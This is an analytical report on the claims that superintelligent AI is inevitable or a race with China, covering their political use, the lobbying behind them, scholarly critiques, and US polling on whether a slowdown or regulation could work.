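# Claims that AI is inevitable or a race with China, and belief that its risks can be governed

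## What do the two narratives claim, and which beliefs do they threaten?

Two claims recur in arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The inevitability narrative is the claim that someone will build powerful AI regardless of what governments, firms or citizens do. The race narrative is the claim that a rival, usually China, will gain a decisive advantage if one's own country slows down. People make both claims especially about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Both claims are partly forecasts and may be correct. But a person who fears AI and accepts either one may also conclude that laws, treaties and pauses are a waste of effort. Whether people do draw that conclusion is an empirical question, and answering it first requires separating the two claims, because they bear on different beliefs.

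Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a recent example of the race narrative on 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Johnson told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." The quotation is from *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a Fox News report that ChinaTechNews republished. According to *Restringir IA em excesso pode beneficiar China* (2026), an account of the interview in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, Johnson objected to Congress acting in a hurry but proposed that it meet the industry's leading executives to work out how best to regulate.

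Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a good recent description of the inevitability narrative, which he rejects, in an essay published on X in November 2026. He complained of lazy thinking in his industry. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* paraphrases the belief he criticised as the Idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem to solve is doing it safely. In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He does expect the technology to come. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote in the essay, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, but he thinks people's choices over the next year will matter a great deal.

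### Three claims that sound like one

The word "inevitable" covers two ideas, and speakers often fold the China argument in with them.

The claim that someone will build powerful AI regardless is a prediction about the end point, so it allows for delays, bans in particular countries and the bankruptcy of any given firm. In the version Wang argues against, people still have to make the AI safe. Someone who believes it may therefore despair of preventing superintelligence but remain quite hopeful about safety research.

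The claim that a rival will win if we slow down presupposes that we can slow down. Johnson's warning would have no point if Congress were unable to hold back American companies. Versions of the claim also differ in how much slowing they allow. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei's version, in which democracies can slow down by up to the length of their companies' lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If nobody will name a number, no lead can ever be long enough to settle the matter.

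People can accept that AI is a race with China and still support rules. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs Humans First, told Fox News that she wanted guardrails for children, workers and national security, and also wanted to make sure China does not win. She and Johnson could agree entirely about China but disagree about how much a particular rule would slow American firms.

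The claim that AI progress cannot be stopped once it has begun is about whether it can be reversed. In *We Can't Put AI Back in the Box*, healthranger makes this claim bluntly. He writes that the "genie is out of the bottle" because the models exist, people have already copied open weights (the files that let anyone run a model on their own hardware) across the internet, and nobody can un-invent the knowledge of how to build them. He is a fringe author who also calls warnings of AI doom a coordinated psychological operation, so this report cites him as an example of the claim, not as an authority.

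For existing models this is hard to dispute. But proposals for a pause mostly concern training new frontier models, which takes more than knowledge. *The great threat from artificial intelligence*, an opinion column in TechCentral.ie, questions whether anyone could say what a "full stop" on AI would look like. But it grants that people could be stopped from training models, though not from writing code, because training depends on scarce chips that only a handful of companies produce. So even if existing models can't be taken back, it doesn't follow that the next one can't be stopped.

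A person can hold any of the three claims without the others. For example, someone might think that a worldwide halt would work but that a halt by the United States alone would give China the lead. That person accepts the race narrative and rejects the inevitability narrative.

### Technological determinism

The claims about arrival and reversal reflect what scholars have long called technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt to it. The main criticism of this view is that it hides decisions. Companies decide what to fund, legislators what to permit and hospitals what to install, and calling the result inevitable spares them from having to defend their decisions.

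Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply the criticism to AI. They write that institutions in health care, policing and finance are adopting AI with little democratic oversight, as if its arrival were inevitable and involved no political choice. They also draw on Bareis and Katzenbach's earlier comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such visions can become locked in, and so help bring about what they predict, because investments must earn returns and promises must be kept.

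Oldenburg and Papyshev read one manifesto from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to accelerate; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They find determinism in all three. This stretches the word, because by their own account MIRI predicts catastrophe *unless* governments act together to halt or slow development. That prediction credits international agreement with a lot of power, and it is a call to act, unlike a claim that catastrophe will happen whatever we do.

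Still, Oldenburg and Papyshev have a point that each camp's manifesto narrows the future to disaster or the camp's preferred remedy, so a reader who finds the remedy implausible is left with only the disaster. A close reading of three texts can't establish whether this happens to actual readers, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

### What people have to believe before they act

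Perceived efficacy is the belief that people are able to do something that would reduce a danger. Psychologists divide it further.

- *Response efficacy* is the belief that a given measure, such as a law or a pause, would reduce the danger if governments adopted it.
- *Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that he or she can carry out the recommended action, for instance writing to a representative.
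- *Collective efficacy* is the belief that a group acting together can bring about the change it wants.

A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone may be able to write the letter but doubt that ten million letters would persuade Congress to act, or be sure that Congress would act but doubt that the resulting law would make AI any safer.

The idea that fear produces resignation when people feel powerless comes largely from research on health warnings, particularly the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, frightened people try to reduce a danger if they think they can do something about it. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that it is beyond their control. The model may not carry over to AI, because reducing AI's risks can depend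 on other people and countries, including China, whereas a smoker can quit alone.

### Which belief each claim lowers

Hope in a policy such as a pause rests on four beliefs: that a government can adopt it, that rivals would also hold back, that the danger would then fall, and that one's own actions can contribute to any of this. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an AFP story, names competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics as obstacles to a slowdown. The government's reluctance bears on the first belief, geopolitics on the second, and competition on both, since companies have rivals too.

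Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* sets out the pessimist's argument that regulation is unlikely to be effective, and that even a feasible pause would not last because the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other. For a pause to last, a rival has to keep holding back after joining, and one that joins in March can leave in June.

The race narrative mainly affects the belief about rivals. It depends on a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people or countries believe or want, and few Americans can directly check what Beijing wants. The inevitability narrative is vaguer. If listeners take it to mean that no government will ever agree to stop, it weakens the belief in adoption. If they take it to mean that the technology would be developed despite any agreement, it weakens the belief that the danger would fall.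 The claim that progress can no longer be stopped also weakens that belief, since it implies that restraint comes too late. Any of these claims can then weaken the belief that one's own action counts, even if it doesn't mention individuals.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States adopts a pause and a 40 per cent chance that rivals follow if it does, and expects the risk to fall by 60 per cent if both happen. The expected cut in risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12 per cent. If a race message lowers the chance that rivals follow to 10 per cent, the expected cut is only 3 per cent.

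| Invented case | Chance of adoption | Chance that rivals follow | Cut in risk if both happen | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Race message | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| "Nobody will ever agree to stop" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.024 |
| "It is already too late" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The race message cuts the expected benefit by three quarters, from 0.12 to 0.03, although the person still thinks adoption as likely as before and a joint pause just as useful. Because the figures are multiplied, reassuring the person about a belief the message didn't change achieves little. Even if this person became certain that Congress would adopt the pause, the expected benefit would rise only to 0.06, half its original value.

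The calculation makes the large assumption that pausing alone does nothing. If *u* is the reduction in risk from unilateral restraint (one country stopping while its rivals continue), the formula becomes 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × *u*), where the second 0.6 is the chance that rivals do not follow. If an American pause on its own would cut the risk by 0.1, the race message lowers the figure from 0.15 to 0.075, leaving half the benefit instead of a quarter. If an American pause on its own would raise the risk by 0.1, perhaps because a less careful rival takes the lead, the message lowers the figure from 0.09 to −0.015.

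A person who arrives at −0.015 has a reason to fight the pause rather than feel resigned, and Johnson was urging something much closer to opposition than to despair. So the race narrative can turn people against restraint by making it look either useless or harmful, and only the first is a loss of perceived efficacy in the sense of "nothing we do will help". Which of the two a listener has reason to believe depends partly on how fast China would advance if America slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes what it calls a common intuition that China would continue at about the same rate until it took the lead.

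The effect of doubt about China also depends on which measure people have in mind. For an American pause, doubt lowers response efficacy from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.06. For a treaty that takes effect only once China has signed (mutual restraint, in which rivals stop together), the same doubt leaves response efficacy at 0.6 but lowers the chance that the treaty ever comes into force from 0.2 to 0.05. A survey that asks whether "a pause" would work, without saying whose, does not distinguish between these cases.

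Suppose a campaign of a million people would raise the chance of adoption by 0.1. Their joint effort would cut risk by an expected 0.024 before the race message and 0.006 after it, and in both cases each person's share is a millionth of the total. Each person can still write the letter, so their self-efficacy is unchanged, but they have less reason to write it.

A low figure for adoption need not come from a belief about technology. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that at the APEC summit in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it. This gave listeners reason to think a treaty less likely. In *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, the commentator De Backer (2026) asks who would stop AI if somebody had to, and finds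 no credible answer in a week's reading. He complains that a kill switch exists but nobody in AI will ever feel obliged to use it. Both are grounds for pessimism, but they concern what particular people are willing to do, and those people may change their minds or lose elections. If the inevitability narrative is true, such changes would not help.

### Wanting a policy and expecting it to work

A person can consistently support a pause and believe it futile. Saying yes to a pollster commits them to nothing, and some people back a measure because they think it right, whatever its prospects. A small chance of success may also be worth having. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and expects a pause to reduce that risk by 3 per cent of its value, expects it to fall to 9.7 per cent. Many people would accept a pause for that three-in-a-thousand chance of averting a catastrophe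 if its drawbacks were small enough.

Someone can just as coherently believe that a pause would work but oppose it, because it would delay medical advances or because they fear Chinese dominance more than AI.

Surveys therefore need to ask separately whether people support a policy and whether they think it would work. A race message may convince people that a pause would fail without reducing their support for it, or it may reduce support by making the pause look harmful rather than futile. Doubt that a pause would work presumably affects poll answers less than actions that take effort, such as giving money or choosing a candidate over this issue, but this also needs testing.

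## Who says AI is inevitable or a race with China, and to what end?

American worries about losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic about a technological contest at least as important as the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument from there. The journalist who wrote it also worked on an academic paper about the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and two others.

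The warning has stayed much the same since 2017, but speakers have used it to ask Washington for quite different things.

### From Facebook's privacy scandal to export controls

In April 2018 senators called Mark Zuckerberg to testify about privacy after Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them that if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the notes he brought with him, which included a similar answer on competition law, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Transformer points out that two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. He may still have been sincere in 2018, since a businessman can want to enter a market and also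 fear the firms in it.

Scholars objected early to the idea of an AI race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethics guidelines, warned that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely, whether the race is real or only a story. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, flagged the "AI arms race" in its 2019 report and found that its loudest proponents were in technology companies and the US defence establishment.

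Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, and Scale AI, then run by Alexandr Wang, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period and Scale won one worth $249 million. Both defence firms gained, but their lobbying did not necessarily cause the increase, since AI was improving quickly and the Pentagon might have spent more on it anyway.

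Many of the people involved in export controls were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and some of those who taught Washington to think of AGI as a race also feared it. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by Paul Triolo, the policy discussion of 2021 and 2022 began with how to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI and turned to how to stop China from reaching AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut off China's access to advanced chips. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's thinking.

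The same is true of Dario Amodei, who proposed in a 2024 essay that a group of democracies build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to keep up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called that year for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China, and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. Also in 2024, the commission that advises Congress on China's economy and security recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this recommendation as evidence that the narrative had taken hold.

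Marc Andreessen instead used the threat of China to argue against AI safety regulation, writing in an essay that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. This is a clever argument to make to people who are afraid of AI, because it redirects their fear to China. Amodei and Andreessen agree that a Chinese lead would be terrible, but they disagree about whether safety rules would cause it.

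### From Wang's advertisement to the Speaker of the House

In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang later wrote that the path to superintelligence is not inevitable. The two statements are compatible, since telling a president that he must win implies that the outcome depends on what he chooses to do.

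On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), lawmakers were worried that America's lead was eroding fast, and the US introduced a new ban on Huawei's AI chips that same month. Announcing the hearing, Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also wanted to beat China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

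Two weeks later the House passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters, Abiri recounts, warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The moratorium did not become law, which suggests that the China argument can be resisted, but the Trump administration then put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan as calling it "imperative" that America and its allies win.

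The statements of September 2026 answered Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development. President Trump replied on 14 September, writing on his social network, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. In a less often quoted part of the same post, he claimed that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* took its headline from that line. Trump is saying that his government could restrain the companies, but he prefers not to add new restraints.

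Speaker Johnson said on CNN that he wanted Congress to discuss regulation with the industry, but his position changed within two days. On 15 September, he told reporters that the companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He said America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, with consequences for "every American family". He also rejected a transnational agency for AI, but expected Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss the technology and "make commitments to one another".

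### Executives who say AI cannot be stopped

Outright statements by executives that AI is unstoppable are harder to find than warnings about China. In one of the clearest, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators in 2023 that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms are public and anyone can easily send software anywhere. His claim, like healthranger's use of the same metaphor, applies only to AI that already exists.

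The quotation appears in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which counts Altman as a believer in inevitability too, though its evidence is indirect. Altman told the senators that his company could release its systems gradually, giving society time to adjust, or could build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once. Leach points out that he didn't mention the option of not building it. She concedes that he never says AI is inevitable, and he may have been defending his release policy.

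When Amodei proposed an AI slowdown in September 2026, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. Still, these executives are the people best placed to claim that market forces leave them no choice, and they didn't respond to Amodei's proposal with that claim.

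For *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) interviewed Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. Ma predicted more bluntly that "No company will actually slow down" and said that each wanted the others to slow while it kept running. Ma was talking about the companies' motives, not the technology, though a reader could easily conclude from this that AI will arrive regardless.

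### What studies of the rhetoric found

Leach's paper is the most systematic study of this language in Congress. She analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Working from transcripts and recordings, she grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. The three that stood out were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and what she calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that carries the country's values and interests.

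Her main claim is that the industry supplied these ideas and senators took them up. Senators did use them. Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so in this pair of examples the senator used the metaphor before the executive did. Lobbyists may have used it with Booker in private, or he may have picked it up from the newspapers, and the hearing transcripts aren't enough to tell which.

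Leach reads Blumenthal's remark as belief in technological inevitability, but that doesn't quite fit the reason he gave, which was that AI resembled a gold rush, with no rules and few people to enforce any. He was describing missing laws, and a senator can help pass them.

It is also unclear how far the industry dominated the hearings. Leach says in one place that 21 people testified and in another that ten of sixteen participants represented industry. In her list of witnesses, she labels Yoshua Bengio as partly "Tech Industry", although he had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

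Her best observation is that industry witnesses described AI both as unstoppable and as so fragile that all but the lightest regulation might stall it. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different things, for instance if AI in general will come whatever happens but the United States could easily lose its lead in it. The race narrative resolves the contradiction in this way, which may be why speakers so often combine it with the inevitability narrative.

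In the testimony, China is both a regulatory model to avoid and a competitor. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, urged the senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation. Dally wanted them to weigh security concerns against preserving the American lead. If China does regulate its AI companies heavily, American rules would be less of a handicap than Dally's argument implies.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, worked with a wider range of material: speeches, hearings, executive orders and the proposals that companies sent to the government in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. He gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the idea that a country should give up safety oversight for speed because each extra month of lead is worth more to its security than anything the oversight could prevent. The idea depends on three assumptions, all of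 which he rejects:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Regulation slows innovation by a lot.
- The lead adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away.

The corporate proposals are his most useful evidence because they attach the China argument to particular requests. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that OpenAI has used the race to argue against restrictions on copyrighted material. An AI company would want cheap training data even if China didn't exist, so the argument is clearly convenient for OpenAI on that point. But the same premise can also support more oversight. Anthropic stressed China's progress too, and asked for federal agencies able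 to assess powerful AI systems quickly.

The quotations in an article like Abiri's are chosen to make a case. They can show that companies and politicians use China as a reason against regulation, and which rules they want to avoid, but not what share of AI policy talk takes this form. Abiri's and Leach's studies cover only what speakers say, so neither has evidence on whether a voter who hears Cruz or Johnson comes to think regulation is pointless, becomes hostile to it, or is unmoved.

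### Is the race an American story?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted the narrative almost entirely by themselves. This is a stronger claim than saying that American companies profit from it.

This is too strong as a claim about technological rivalry in general. Abiri finds plenty of competitive language from Beijing. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party newspaper that AI was a commanding height in the competition between major powers. Abiri also thinks competition helped persuade Beijing to soften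 its 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped a general licensing requirement but kept security assessments. He admits the evidence on motives is more circumstantial than in the American case, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is more plausible if it concerns a race to AGI or superintelligence in particular. Xi's quoted remarks are about chips, software and self-reliance, and contain nothing like Aschenbrenner's picture of a finish line after which the winner controls the world. Quotations from leaders can't show on their own what China is actually aiming for. Chinese state media treat the race as an American anxiety. Qi's article presents both the call to slow down and Johnson's refusal to stop as ways of containing China.

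### Paid campaigns

Wang's newspaper page is the plainest example of an AI executive paying to spread the argument. Some standing organisations also use the China narrative. In an interview with Responsible Statecraft, the journalist Shakeel Hashim named the Hill and Valley Forum, which he called very hawkish, and the American Edge Project, which Meta funds. He said experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". Hashim edits Transformer and is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, so he is not an independent source. Lobbyists can also keep using an argument out of habit, so their use of this one does not by itself show that it works.

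Andreessen offers better evidence that the narrative works on politicians. He has said that policymakers start out in favour of regulating AI, but switch to wanting American companies to beat the Chinese once he brings up China. He has an interest in believing this, and nobody else can check his account of these private conversations. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, made much the same point to Transformer as a criticism, saying that if you attach the word China to anything in Washington, "you can get it done". If they are right, the narrative changes what politicians want, which is a different effect from convincing the public that nothing can be done.

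A newer version of the argument is that opposition to AI is a Chinese project. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an opinion article from the American Enterprise Institute, describes China as an "extraordinarily influential force" in local fights over data centres. His evidence is an OpenAI report that actors originating in China had used the company's models in influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. The report is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show that the operations changed anyone's mind, and people had their own reasons to object to a data centre next door. Trump's line about a conspiracy that only pleases China is a similar accusation. Such accusations don't change listeners' beliefs about whether regulation works, but they might make listeners reluctant to be seen supporting it.

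### Interest and sincerity

The AI Now Institute says that merging economic and security goals in the name of an arms race is "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. The history above supports this. But nearly everybody else in the debate has something to gain too, and opponents of each position say so.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. He added that companies want to slow down because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. The Straits Times reports that Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. The two accusations conflict, since a rule that bankrupts the leading companies does not protect them. Having an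 interest in the outcome does not make anyone wrong, and that includes Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is the foundation once called Open Philanthropy. Transformer's own history names the foundation as one of the bodies that shaped Biden's policy.

Motive matters most when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something. Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much on AI deserves extra suspicion because his company was selling AI to the Pentagon. But anyone can examine his argument that the country quickest to put new technology to military use will win wars, and judge it on its merits regardless of his motive.

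Many people who make these claims believe them. In Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (June 2026), one participant described the race as mostly an after-the-fact "rationalization of policy" in America, but added that some people in both countries really do see a race and that it drives their work. Amodei seems to be one of them. In the week he called for slower development, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down as well. Someone who cited China only to escape regulation would have had little reason to call for a slowdown.

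Another argument for a race does not depend on company profits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from the writings of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to invent weapons and defences that no rival can match, perhaps including defences against nuclear missiles. It could then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself and stay ahead for good. Each step is disputable, and the argument assumes that the leader can keep control of its own AI, which many people who fear AI doubt. But anyone who accepts the steps has a serious reason to care who gets there first. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose paper calls the race a fiction, considers it plausible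 that AI will at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

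## What do polls show about belief in inevitability and in the race?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and most expect powerful AI to arrive anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the fullest polling comparison of these two views. The institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, had the polling firm Bryson Gillette question 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

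Respondents read about two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Only 5 per cent wanted companies to develop either kind "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the same poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

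| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should develop it, at least until it is proven safe and controllable | 57% | 64% |
| Someone will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure what will happen | 10% | 11% |

The institute's summary adds that around half of respondents expected development to happen "quickly with minimal safeguards". Bryson Gillette's longer, more exact report shows that half expected minimal safeguards for expert-level AI, but for superhuman AI this was only the most common answer.

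So about ten times as many people expect a rush as want one. Bryson Gillette's report calls this "the perceived inevitability of development", which is too strong. Someone who puts the chance of superhuman AI at 60 per cent will naturally answer that it is coming, despite thinking there is a fair chance it isn't. Someone else may be certain it is coming because they think Congress could stop it but won't try. Neither person believes the inevitability narrative, which is that superhuman AI would come even if governments tried to stop it.

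Similarly, not all of the 23 per cent who expected something to prevent superhuman AI were expressing faith in regulation. Some were thinking of governments, but others were thinking of limits to technological progress.

The descriptions were fair background, but they may also have raised expectations and made respondents less likely to answer "never". Respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or weeks.

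In Bryson Gillette's poll, respondents who knew more about what current AI can do were more likely to expect expert-level AI and also more likely to oppose developing it now. Among those who scored high on this knowledge, 86 per cent expected someone to develop it and 71 per cent wanted nobody to do so yet, if ever. Among low scorers, the figures were 59 and 45 per cent. Many people therefore hold both views at once. This is only a correlation, and knowledge could be raising both numbers, so the poll can't rule out that expecting AI makes some people give up on limiting it.

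### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

Two polls in September 2026 followed Amodei's call for slower development and Trump's reply. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

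CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the other poll, which YouGov conducted a week earlier. Most respondents wanted AI to slow down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

These answers can be consistent. People who say that AI is moving too fast are comparing its pace with one they would find comfortable, while people who want to be faster than China are comparing it with a rival's. Someone could want both countries to slow down with America ahead, or want Washington to slow China down through measures such as export controls. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 61 per cent of Democrats and 72 per cent of Republicans supported export controls to keep AI from adversaries. The institute advocates caution in AI development.

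Two majorities can also consist partly of different people. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 60 per cent called competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Because the two figures add up to 124, at least 24 per cent gave both answers, and as many as 60 per cent could have.

Few Americans think the United States leads China in AI, although the race narrative usually warns that it will lose its lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was. Another 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent weren't sure.

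Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological competitiveness, found that 15 per cent of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) compares this with 1965, when nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is shaky, because it is easier to think that your country is ahead today than to be confident about its position in ten years.

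Nearly all of this polling covers Americans. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), published by Politico, reports one exception, a global poll which found that people in key countries allied to the United States increasingly see China as the leader in AI. A German or a Canadian may believe this without thinking that restraint at home is pointless, since their own country was never expected to win. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people what their own government's rules could achieve.

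How much Americans appear to care about leading in AI depends on how pollsters measure it. Pew found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent rated American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. A rating of 6 is just above the midpoint, and many of Pew's "somewhat important" group might have chosen it. RAND's figure falls to 56.5 per cent if only ratings of 8 or more are counted.

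RAND concludes that the public appears to want winning the race to be a top national priority. Its questions can't show that, because respondents didn't have to choose between priorities. A person could rate American leadership at 10 and also rate safety, jobs and electricity bills at 10.

Worry about AI and interest in the race are also both higher among older people, which is a reason not to treat them as opposites. Pew found that 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of people under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters aged 65 and over were the most worried, with 73 per cent more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, compared with 41 per cent of voters under 35.

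### When people have to choose

Making respondents choose between two options gives a better idea of their priorities. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred developing AI carefully to manage its risks, and 2 in 10 preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The question favored the careful option, since hardly anyone is against being careful, and choosing it didn't require voters to accept that China would win.

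Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 chose stricter rules for AI even if this meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Under the same condition, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In a survey a year earlier, a majority preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive, and a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz, who works for Change Research, concludes that voters want both safety and a lead over China, but most choose safety when they have to pick.

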